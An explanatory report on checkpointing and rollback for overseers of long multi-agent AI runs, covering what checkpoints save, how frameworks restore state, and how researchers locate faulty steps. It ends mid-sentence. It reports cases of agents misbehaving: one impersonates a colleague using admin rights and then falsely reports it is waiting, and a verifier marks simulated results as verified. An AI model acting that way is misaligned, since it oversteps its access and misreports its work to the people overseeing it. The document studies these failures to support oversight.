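# Checkpoints and rollback for steering long multi-agent AI runs

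## Long agent runs and the idea of saving them

Checkpointing means saving the state of a running computation at intervals, so that it can resume from a saved state if something goes wrong. Engineers have used it for decades on long scientific calculations, and developers now apply it to AI agents, which can work for days on one task and divide the work among many copies of a model. One part of such a run can go wrong while the others do useful work. The overseer (the person or monitoring system entitled to inspect, stop, roll back or redirect the run) could let the run continue or start again from scratch. Checkpoints are meant to let the overseer go back to a point before the fault, correct the agent that went wrong, and keep the rest of the work.

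### Agents, contexts and workspaces

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a command that edits a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its context is the text it sees when it decides: instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work side by side on shared files and services, describes the context as append-only, meaning that each step adds to the history without changing what is already there. So once an agent has read a value from a file, that value stays in its context as a fixed premise, even if somebody later changes the file.

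An agent's workspace is the set of files it works on. A fault can be in the agent's context, its workspace or both. When an agent misreads a table, the false belief is at first only in its context, and the files are undamaged. Once the agent edits the files based on that belief, they are wrong too.

Large tasks often go to several agents at once. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends starting with an orchestrator that divides the task among subagents, each working in its own context. This keeps irrelevant material out of each context and lets the subagents work in parallel. However, in Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill for a model's work) as a single agent on an equivalent task.

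These runs have become very large. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 for long technical work. According to its product page, the model can work on loosely defined engineering tasks for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

### Why starting again is expensive

It makes sense to restart a five-minute run that goes wrong, but with a run of several days, the cost alone is a reason to hesitate. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so if a thousand subagents have each written 100,000 tokens, their output has cost $4,000, not including the tokens they read.

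Lyu and colleagues measured a related kind of wasted work. They tested a method from databases in which agents work freely and the system checks at the end whether anything an agent relied on has been overwritten. If so, the agent redoes its whole task, and its earlier reasoning, tool calls and unfinished products are discarded. On ten workloads designed to make agents conflict, there were 0.95 such restarts per trial. The method used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one after another, and it was slower.

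A restart also repeats work that was already right, and may get it wrong the second time. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately malformed test files that it had to leave untouched. It repaired the library correctly, then ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files. When the agent carried on, it recreated malformed files whose contents did not match the originals, and it met 9 of the 10 requirements. Restarting from scratch restored the originals but discarded the repairs. After 26 restarts, which failed in varying ways, the last attempt met 8 requirements. An agent that went back to just before the catalogue step kept the repairs, recovered the files and met all 10.

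That is one case, chosen by the developers of the winning system. Their wider results on restarting are mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of command-line tasks, restarting with notes from earlier attempts succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 78.7% for carrying on and 83.1% for going back. On the developers' own benchmark, restarting did better than carrying on but worse than going back.

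### Where checkpointing comes from

The technique developed in high-performance computing (HPC), where one simulation may occupy thousands of processors for days and the loss of a single processor can stop the whole calculation. Even if each computer fails only once in ten years, ten thousand of them together will have a failure about every nine hours. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) cites an analysis of 273 days of logs from a machine with about 163,000 processor cores, which found that system failures tended to affect jobs with many processes more than smaller jobs that ran for longer.

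By 2024 the average time between failures on flagship supercomputers had dropped to a few hours, according to *AutoCheck* (2024), while the programs running on them could need several days. *Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques* (2022) repeats an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for large jobs on exascale machines, the newest and largest class. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) puts the interval at hours, a safer figure to use because the paper was written with those machines in service.

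Failures every few hours can greatly delay a long program. Suppose failures occur at random, on average once every *M* hours, and a program needs *T* hours without interruption. The chance that it finishes on the first attempt is e^(−*T*/*M*). If every failure sends the program back to the beginning, the average time to finish is *M*(e^(*T*/*M*) − 1). A 24-hour program on a machine that fails every six hours on average has about a 2% chance of finishing on the first attempt and takes more than 13 days on average.

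Checkpoint/restart removes most of that loss. The program periodically writes its state to storage that survives a failure, and a fresh copy can then load the latest saved state and continue. Scientific programs suit this well. *AutoCheck* describes them as typically consisting of some preparation, one long main loop and some final processing, so a programmer or an analysis tool can identify the variables worth saving.

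Research on separate processes that send each other messages is a closer precedent for groups of agents. *A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* (Elnozahy et al., 2002) reviews this research and cites work from as early as 1972. Much of the difficulty is in finding saved states of different processes that are compatible with each other, which the literature calls a consistent cut.

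### Crashes and wrong decisions

HPC engineers built these methods mainly for crashes, which are relatively easy to recover from. The process stops, so people learn of the crash almost at once. The latest checkpoint normally predates the crash and is sound, and people can rerun the program without changing it.

None of this holds when an agent makes a wrong decision and carries on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, while every process ran normally.

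HPC has a similar problem with silent errors, such as a flipped bit in memory that changes a number without stopping the program. *Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques* points out that the latest checkpoint may already contain the corrupted state, and that recovery from it may be impossible. An agent's wrong decision has the same effect, with the added difficulty that the data can be intact and still be wrong.

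Crash recovery for agents has the same limitation. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), Kiran Prakash describes a pattern in which the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record. The record also includes any mistaken steps. Under the heading "Durable is not the same as correct", Prakash discusses what remains unsolved.

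Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to trace their faults. Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the failures, and fabricated facts or results started another 26%. In the larger of their two collections, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of two thirds of the run's length later. In 72% of all failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified.

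These proportions call for some caution because a language model did the annotation, no human has checked it so far, and most of the runs were question-answering tasks of a few dozen steps or fewer, far shorter than work that lasts days. Still, when a fault enters early and is discovered late, going back is both attractive and difficult. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

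The two kinds of fault are not always easy to separate. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model provider crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so the crash looked like a bad answer. A fault can also arise between agents that each did their own job properly. Lyu and colleagues recorded one agent repairing services that ran a faulty software version while another made a trial copy of one of those services. The copying agent had read the version number before the repair, so the copy kept the faulty version even though both agents reported success.

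Silent faults matter most to overseers, because nothing but an overseer will stop them. Users already use the same recovery tools for crashes and silent faults, with poor results. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features after events such as a crashed run or an agent deleting the wrong files. Only 19 described a full recovery. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. People probably write more often about recoveries that fail, so the true success rates may be higher, but this bias would have to be strong for the true rates to be good.

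### The basic operations

A checkpoint is a saved copy of chosen parts of a run's state from which the run can continue. Rollback returns a running system to the state recorded in an earlier checkpoint. Resuming continues execution from a saved state, and forking starts a second continuation from a checkpoint while keeping the first. Interrupting an agent halts it but does not by itself undo anything. Safe interruptibility concerns whether an agent might resist being halted or learn to avoid it.

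It matters which parts of a run a checkpoint saves. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, call the line between what a checkpoint restores and what it leaves alone the recovery boundary. Some systems they examined save the conversation but not the files, and others do roughly the reverse. No checkpoint of an agent restores the outside world, so rollback cannot erase external effects such as a sent email.

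### A run with three subagents

In a hypothetical run, an orchestrator starts three subagents, A, B and C, at minute 0. A cleans a client's data, B analyses the data, and C writes to the client. Each subagent saves its own state every 20 minutes, but they save at different times.

| Minute | Event | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B and C start | |
| 20 | | A |
| 25 | The orchestrator sends A a clarification | C |
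| 30 | | B |
| 35 | A wrongly drops a column from the data | |
| 38 | A writes its cleaned file | |
| 40 | | A |
| 45 | | C |
| 50 | | B |
| 55 | B reads A's file and sends C a summary | |
| 60 | The summary reaches C | A |
| 65 | | C |
| 70 | | B |
| 75 | C emails the client | |
| 80 | The overseer notices the fault | |

Nothing crashes in this run. The file opens normally, B's analysis produces numbers, and C's email may read well. The detection delay, the time between a fault and its discovery, is 45 minutes. A also cannot restore the column with the tool that removed it. Zhuang and colleagues give dropping a column, which discards its values, as an example of a routine operation that its own tool cannot reverse.

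By minute 80, the three subagents have done a combined 240 minutes of work. A worked for 35 minutes before the fault, B for 55 before reading the bad file, and C for 60 before receiving the summary. The error did not affect those 150 minutes of work, but a full restart would discard them.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes a recovery method for long agent tasks and reduces the problem to when to intervene, where to resume and what information to keep after the rollback. Having three subagents raises more questions. What did A save at minute 20: its context, its files or both? How does an overseer who sees a bad email at minute 80 trace it to a decision at minute 35? If A returns to minute 20, what happens to the clarification it received at minute 25? Do B and C have to go back too, and which of their saved states are compatible with A's? What can anyone do about the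 email? What should the overseer change so that A does not drop the same column again? Is saving worth the overhead in the many runs where nothing goes wrong?

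## What a checkpoint of an agent run contains

In the hypothetical run, A has a checkpoint from minute 20, before it dropped the column. Whether restoring it helps depends on what it contains. If the checkpoint holds only A's context, A returns to a point where it has not yet cleaned the data, but the damaged files are still in its workspace, and A may mistake them for the client's originals. If it holds only the files, the column comes back, but A's context still records the cleaning as finished, so A has no reason to redo it.

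*Safe to Resume?* (Wu et al.) describes such cases with a simple model. A run has several parts that change separately, such as the main agent, a subagent, the workspace and a tool that stays open. A checkpoint saves the states of some of these parts. After a rollback, those parts are in their saved states, while the other parts and the outside world are in their current states. This combination may never have existed in the original run.

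The parts outside *K* can be older or newer than the restored parts. After a crash, an unsaved part often has to start from the beginning, which makes it older. When an overseer rolls back a run that is still going, the unsaved parts keep their later state.

### Context, plan and task progress

The context is text, and so is the plan if the agent has written one down, so both are easy to save. For some tasks, a checkpoint needs nothing else. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that going back in early question-answering tasks only meant cutting the prompt history at an earlier point. An agent that loses its context loses its instructions and any record of what it has tried, and can only guess at them from the files.

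In long runs, the software may save space by replacing older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. The checkpoint then has to include the summary, because that is what the model saw. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, saves the results of compaction, according to the institute's *Agent Checkpointing*.

Restored text can also change meaning. An agent may have written that it will use "the current version" of a file, and after a rollback that phrase can refer to a newer file. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references of this kind in the runs they tested, most often "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). They recommend that agents record exact times, versions and names instead. They also found that vague plans made restored runs less predictable. If the saved text does not specify whether to inspect a file or change it first, a small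 random difference can lead the agent to act differently.

The framework, the software that starts the agents and passes work between them, usually tracks task progress. It records which tasks are complete, what they produced and what comes next. Without this record, a resumed run may repeat finished work or skip unfinished work. A checkpoint should also include messages in transit. Checkpoints in Microsoft's Agent Framework contain these messages, along with requests that still await a reply. However, developers who add their own components must write code to save and restore each component's state, or the checkpoint will not contain it.

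Inspect saves the total tokens, money and time a run has used, and restores these totals when the run resumes. Checkpoints from older versions lack the totals, so the count restarts at zero, and even the current version does not restore limits that apply to only part of a run. An overseer who relies on a usage limit should check that it survives a restore, since a run that loses its count each time could use far more than intended.

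### Files and running processes

The usual way to save a workspace is to store an initial copy of the files and then only the changes. If the checkpoint leaves files out, the agent may rely on work that no longer exists. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent checks a configuration file and records that it is valid. After a crash, the framework restores that record, but the workspace restarts from its original template, so the agent uses a file it never checked.

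A running program, such as a database server or a Python session with a large table loaded, also has state in memory. Dong and colleagues explain why the files and this memory have to be restored together. If only the files are restored, the program still holds the contents of files that no longer exist, and if only the memory is restored, the program works on files that have changed since the checkpoint. Saving the memory means pausing the program and writing out everything it holds, which is much slower than saving a few changed files.

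Leaving layers out of a checkpoint can do a lot of damage. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed, crashing each run once at a random point. After the crash, they replayed the agent's recorded actions in one version of the test and had a live model continue in the other.

| What they recovered | Solved in replay | Solved by a live model |
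|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing (restart from the beginning) | 100% | 100% |

A live model can rebuild some of what is missing, which explains why it did better than the replay when only the conversation was restored. When the files were restored too, it succeeded on seven fewer of the 50 tasks than the replay did. The researchers attribute this to the agent noticing that something is missing and making repairs that take the run further off course. Restarting was reliable because they had picked tasks that the agent could solve, but it took a median of 1.55 times as long as an undisturbed run with the live model and 1.81 times as long in replay.

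These tasks rely heavily on shell commands (instructions typed at a command line), so they probably show the problem at its worst. The tests also involved crashes, which destroy unsaved processes, whereas a rollback can leave them running.

Software cannot easily determine from a command what to save. In the same researchers' records, 60.4% of tool calls were shell commands, and a command that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints a number, rewrites a hundred files or starts a server. Crab therefore monitors what changes in the operating system after each turn and saves accordingly.

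### Permissions and credentials

An agent often needs a credential, such as a password or an access key, to use a service. If the checkpoint leaves it out, the resumed run cannot use the service until someone supplies it again. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a system for long evaluations called Hawk. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, Hawk does not store secrets, so users must supply them again when they resume a run, or the run visibly fails at its first call to an outside service.

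Saving credentials is riskier. Anyone who can read the checkpoint can use them, and a restored copy may still work after the user meant to withdraw it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, warns that cached credentials can remain usable long after that point.

A rollback can also undo an overseer's changes to permissions. Suppose an overseer becomes suspicious of A at minute 50 and takes away its right to delete files. If A's checkpoint includes its permissions, a rollback to minute 20 restores that right. It is safer to keep permissions outside the checkpoint and look up the current ones when the run resumes.

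Checkpoint storage also needs protection. Microsoft tells developers never to load checkpoints from a source that somebody may have tampered with, because files in some formats can run harmful code when loaded.

### The model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An agent run uses them without changing them, so thousands of agents can share one copy, and the checkpoint only has to name the model. (If the task is to train a new model, that model's weights are part of the workspace.)

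The model name must identify an exact version. A general product name may refer to a different model next month, and providers withdraw old versions. A restored run would then continue with a model that did not write the earlier steps and may read the plan differently. If A keeps the column this time, the overseer can't tell whether the correction or the new model is the reason. Hawk lets users change the model configuration, but not the agent's code, when they resume a run, so any such change needs to be recorded.

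Sampling settings matter for a similar reason. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws a token using those probabilities. Settings such as the temperature control how often it draws an unlikely token. If the checkpoint omits these settings, the restored agent may behave more erratically or more rigidly than before. Even with the same settings, the software can draw a different token, which may lead to a different action.

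A checkpoint does not need to include the model's cached computation. As the model reads its context, it stores intermediate results for each token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. In a standard language model, these results depend only on the weights and the text up to that token, so the provider can discard them and rebuild them by running the same text through the same model, with only small rounding differences. Rebuilding them takes some time and money. The checkpoint must contain the exact text the model saw, because a summary would produce different results. When a rollback shortens the context, the cached results for the remaining text are still valid.

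### The outside world

All a checkpoint can hold about the outside world is a record of what the agent did there and what it assumed. If the record of actions is missing, the agent may repeat an action or lose track of its result. If the assumptions are out of date, the agent may make mistakes by relying on them.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrects entries in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If only the local files are rolled back, the report no longer matches the database. The paper's system treats the local files and the database as one state and tries to reverse the remote changes with further actions. None of the nine earlier systems in the paper's comparison fully managed both local and remote state.

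### How current systems save and restore

Wu and colleagues classified 12 systems by the main kind of state they restore. Five restore the framework's state, four the workspace, and three the whole sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs.

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, is in the first group. Developers describe the work as a graph whose nodes are steps such as a model call. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each super-step, a round in which all the nodes that are due run, possibly in parallel. The checkpoint contains the messages and results so far and the nodes to run next. If a node fails, LangGraph keeps the results of the nodes that finished in that round. When a run returns to an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph skips the nodes before it and reruns the later ones, including their model calls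 and requests to outside services.

LangGraph's checkpoints have two gaps that overseers should know about. A faster mode saves only when the run ends or pauses, so there are no intermediate points to return to. According to LangChain, long-term memory, such as user preferences and shared facts, is kept in a separate store outside the graph's state, so rolling back the graph will not remove a false note that an agent has written there.

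CrewAI, another framework, saves a checkpoint after each completed task by default. Each checkpoint contains the agents' memory, the task outputs and the event history. A resumed run skips the completed tasks. This is convenient when tasks are short, but if a three-hour task goes wrong in its last ten minutes, the nearest default checkpoint is from before the task began. Developers can save after every model call instead, which creates many more files.

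Coding agents, the second group, mainly save files. Cline, which works inside a code editor, saves them in a hidden repository managed by Git, the standard tool for tracking file versions. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a save after every file edit or command. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the files keeps useful discussion, but the conversation may still include a report that the tests passed on code that is no longer there.

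Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also uses a hidden Git repository, but saves before a change. Checkpoints are off by default. When they are on, Hermes saves before it edits a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive, at most once per folder in each turn of the conversation. It skips files larger than 10 MB, which could easily include the data that A was cleaning.

Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* also describes some rules that Wu and colleagues' *Safe to Resume?* omits. By default, a Hermes rollback leaves alone any file that differs from what the agent's editing tools last wrote. This protects changes the user made by hand, but it would also leave a file that the agent damaged with a shell command as it is, unless the user asks for a full restore. Hermes also undoes the latest turn of the conversation, but only if that turn made the checkpoint or came after it.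 A user who goes back ten turns therefore gets the old files but a conversation missing only its last turn. If the agent's commands run in a container, a common kind of sandbox, Hermes will not roll back at all.

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and can restore the code, the conversation or both. It keeps file copies for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session. This schedule suits a person who sends frequent messages, but an agent that works for two days on a single prompt has only one checkpoint, from before it started. Restoring a checkpoint also does not undo file changes made by shell commands or, in most cases, by subagents, so it cannot undo much of the work in a run with many subagents. Anthropic advises users to rely on Git for those changes.

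Some other products restore the files and the conversation together. In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, restoring a checkpoint returns both to the same point, according to Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, saves both before a file change, along with the action the agent was about to take. After a restore, it proposes that action again, and the user can run, change or ignore it, according to Google's *Checkpointing*.

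E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes, belongs to the third group. When the developer's program triggers a save, E2B copies the sandbox, including its files, memory and running programs. The save briefly pauses the sandbox, which breaks its open network connections. To restore, the developer starts a new sandbox from the saved copy. The original can keep running, so restoring works like a fork, and an overseer can compare the two sandboxes.

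E2B can now also save a sandbox's files without its memory, as *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes. A sandbox started from one of these copies has to reboot, so the programs that were running are lost. If the agent runs outside the sandbox and only sends commands into it, which is a common arrangement, even a full copy of the sandbox does not contain the agent's context.

### How often restored state goes wrong

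Wu and colleagues tested five of these systems on 347 benchmark tasks each, 1,735 executions in all. The tasks included programming, system administration, database queries and a simulated household. After each run they picked one checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own tools and ran the later steps again. They looked for five types of failure:

- Incomplete state: the checkpoint leaves out something inside the system that the resumed run needs.
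- Inconsistent state: two restored parts come from different moments and contradict each other. For example, the conversation reports a successful test, but the code is from before the repair that the agent tested.
- Changed external state: something outside has changed since the save. An agent might restore an old list of recipients and send documents to somebody who has since left the company.
- Divergent replay: the agent starts from the same state but gets a different result, while an approval or test result from the first attempt may still count.
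- Unrecorded effect: an action outside the system has already happened, but the restored agent has no record of it. It might create a second access key and leave the first one active.

A group of AI agents searched the runs for these failures, and the researchers checked every result by hand. The automated search was almost always right. The table gives the number of affected runs out of 347 for each system.

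| System | Incomplete state | Inconsistent state | Changed external state | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All five | 1,166 (67.2%) | 489 (28.2%) | 198 (11.4%) | 1,174 (67.7%) | 40 (2.3%) |

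LangGraph and CrewAI do not save the workspace, so their checkpoints were nearly always incomplete. The state they do save was consistent because it all comes from a single moment. Hermes and Cline also save files and had somewhat fewer incomplete checkpoints, but in about 70% of their executions the restored files and conversation did not match. Saving files as well as the conversation is of limited use unless both are restored to the same point. Cline users would presumably avoid many of these mismatches by always restoring both.

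E2B had neither problem inside the sandbox, because it saves the files and the memory together. It did no better than Hermes or Cline when something outside the sandbox had changed. CrewAI's zero in that column is hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to CrewAI saving at the start of a task, but another part of the paper and CrewAI's own documentation both describe it as saving at the end.

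The researchers counted any mismatch that could affect the outcome, whether or not the task then failed, so these figures do not mean that two thirds of rollbacks end badly. Divergent replay needs particular care, because an overseer who sends A back to minute 20 wants A to do something different. The danger is that something from the first attempt carries over, such as an approval the overseer gave for A's first plan. The researchers chose checkpoints at random, whereas an overseer would pick one for a reason, and nobody has measured whether that makes these failures more or less common.

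Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks did anything lasting outside the system. They could be far more frequent in a run where agents send emails or make payments. In a separate experiment on such actions, neither saving a checkpoint before the action nor saving it afterward reliably prevented errors.

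## Finding the faulty step and choosing where to go back to

Restoring even a complete checkpoint cannot repair a run if the checkpoint already contains the fault. In the hypothetical run, A dropped the column at minute 35 and the overseer noticed at minute 80. A saved checkpoints at minutes 40 and 60, and both contain the damaged data. Only the checkpoint from minute 20 is clean. Restoring the latest one, as after a crash, would take A back to minute 60, and A would carry on with the damaged data.

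The clean checkpoint must also still exist. If the run kept only the latest two checkpoints of each subagent to save space, it would have deleted A's minute-20 checkpoint at minute 60, before anyone knew of a problem. Runs that take longer to detect errors need to keep older checkpoints.

The overseer does not need to know the exact minute of the fault, because any estimate between minutes 20 and 40 leads to the same checkpoint. An estimate of minute 42 leads to the checkpoint from minute 40, which keeps the fault and wastes the whole attempt. An estimate of minute 15 leads back to the start, which loses only 20 minutes of A's good work. An overseer who is unsure is therefore usually better off choosing the earlier checkpoint.

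### Silent errors in HPC

HPC engineers have the same problem with silent errors such as flipped bits. The newest checkpoint may already contain the error, and the calculation may already have used the wrong number to compute others.

The usual remedy is to keep several checkpoints and test the data regularly. A simulation of a closed physical system can check, for example, whether the total energy has stayed constant. If the program runs this test before every save, the last checkpoint that passed is the one to go back to. The test can miss small errors, so a checkpoint that passed may still contain some.

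Agents can use similar tests. If the software had compared the columns in A's cleaned file with those in the client's original before each save, it would have found the difference at minute 40. The detection delay would have been five minutes, and B would not have read the file yet. But somebody has to think of the test in advance, and few agent tasks have a rule as dependable as the conservation of energy, since even removing a column can be a legitimate part of cleaning data.

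### Finding the fault in a log

Where no such test exists, somebody has to read the log. This is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains the logs of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions, often by searching the web. Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four subagents, produced 58 of the logs, and teams that a program assembled for each question produced the other 126.

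Three experts labelled each run with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They worked from the logs, without rerunning the agents. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent at fault, and was right 53.5% of the time on average. Going step by step worked best for naming the faulty step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

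A model can also blame the right agent for the wrong step. The 2026 paper *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports that GPT-4o, reading whole logs, named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One runs but the right step in only 6.9%. An overseer who trusted such an answer would roll the subagent back to the wrong point.

However, an overseer can roll back without knowing the exact faulty step. When GPT-4o read the whole log of a Magentic-One run, its estimate was within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time. With an estimate that close and checkpoints at least five steps apart, an overseer can reach a clean state by going back to the second checkpoint before the estimated step.

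### Results from 2026

Newer methods do better by tracing how information moved between agents. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the wrong final answer back through the steps that supplied its information. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. A model then predicts which of at most four suspect steps, if corrected, would have saved the run. With GPT-4o, the method found the exact step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% of the others.

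Tracing information is not always enough to find the faulty step, because an agent can misuse a correct source. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the answer. The paper's method therefore checks whether each agent faithfully used what it received. It found the faulty step in 31.0% of the Magentic-One runs and 54.0% of the other runs.

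Two more studies tested other kinds of runs. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on labelled failures. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 long failed runs, labelled by hand. The table shows the highest exact-step score for each set of runs in these four studies.

| Set of runs | Errors | Typical steps per run | Best exact-step score |
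|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Planted by researchers | 6 | 90.9% |
| Who&When, assembled teams | Natural | 10 | 54.0% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 | 27.1% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | Natural | 33 | 32.8% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 150 | 24.1% |

The tasks and methods also differ between the sets, so length alone may not explain the decline. The score of 90.9% is weak evidence of performance on real runs, because the test runs were short and researchers had planted the errors. It also depended on training with similar examples. When Duan and colleagues tested their model on agent systems it had not seen in training, it found 49% of the planted errors, no better than always choosing the last step.

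The long runs most resemble the work checkpoints are meant for. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error. The best method picked a step within five steps of the labeled error 37.4% of the time. It named the right agent 51.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task. On a subset of 200 runs, the best exact-step scores were 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Newer models may do better.

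People also struggle to find the faulty step in these runs. When two annotators independently labelled the same long run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. The low scores therefore partly reflect disagreement about which step was faulty.

The agent that produces the bad output is often not the one that made the mistake. In the multi-agent runs in this collection, *CoLFA* (2026) attributes 65.3% of the decisive errors at decision steps to agents other than the one that gave the final output. In the hypothetical run, the bad email comes from C, but rolling back C alone would leave A's file unchanged.

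### Uncertain labels

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 Who&When cases based on GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. They considered the label uncertain in 14 cases, sometimes for more than one reason.

In nine cases, the agents had made several attempts within one run. In one of these, they tried to find a web page first by scrolling and later by using a calendar, and the attempts went wrong at different points, so no single step explains the failure. In five cases, an orchestrator and a subagent were both at fault. During the calendar attempt, for example, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click on something that did not exist, and that agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven cases, the researchers saw no clear error at the step the original annotators had settled on.

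| Model | Step accuracy, 15 certain cases | Step accuracy, 14 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on runs with clear labels and worse on runs with uncertain ones, which suggests that some of its "mistakes" were reasonable answers. But there were so few cases that one answer changes a score by about seven points, and the uncertain runs may be harder to diagnose. Ma and colleagues also had a reason to look for weak labels, because their own method doesn't use labels and instead changes a suspected step and reruns the agents from there.

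The labels can also attribute a software failure to an agent. Wang and colleagues found that the labels attribute the failure to one of the other agents in 21 of the 25 runs in which the software supplied the final answer after the orchestrator crashed.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping each annotator's answer and reasons instead of settling on a single step. This would suit rollback, because a run can have several good restore points. After three failed attempts, the best restore point may be the start of the most promising one. If the orchestrator gave a bad instruction, rolling back only the subagent would leave it with the same instruction.

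### Where errors enter and what could catch them

A label that everybody accepts may still point to a step that is too late for a rollback. Wang and colleagues looked for the point where the error first entered each failed run, then compared their results with the Who&When labels. The two matched in 40 of 88 runs. In 11 runs the labelled step came first, usually because it was a real mistake that the agents later repaired. In the other 37, the error had entered before the labelled step, by a median of three steps. Usually the plan or a list of supposed facts already contained a wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it at the labelled step. Restoring a checkpoint from just before that step would also restore the assumption.

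A language model made these judgments, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but research on coding agents supports the same conclusion. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs by hand and found that failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover.

Wang and colleagues found that 34 of 95 runs had a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. If an overseer goes back far enough to correct the first fault, the run may still fail because of the second.

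The same study asked which controls could have noticed each error and reached the part of the run that it affected.

| Control | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| A separate model that checks the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Fixed task requirements, written down at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the files or web pages before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping a run that makes no progress | 40% |
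| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Checkpoints | 1% |

Checkpoints probably score so low because saving a state does not reveal that anything is wrong with it. Another control has to detect the error. The percentages are estimates from reading logs, since nobody reran the agents with these controls in place.

An agent or a tool noticed something wrong in 29 of the runs, but no response removed the error completely. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief, then ran into the same problem again. A rollback has an advantage over telling the agent to try again because it can remove the false belief from the agent's context if it goes back far enough.

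### Choosing a range of steps

As single guesses are often wrong, an overseer may prefer a range of steps that probably contains the fault. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, developed a way to calculate one. A model first gives every step a score for how likely it is to be the decisive error. If a run has *n* steps with scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the method adds up the scores from step *j* to the end and divides by the length of the run:

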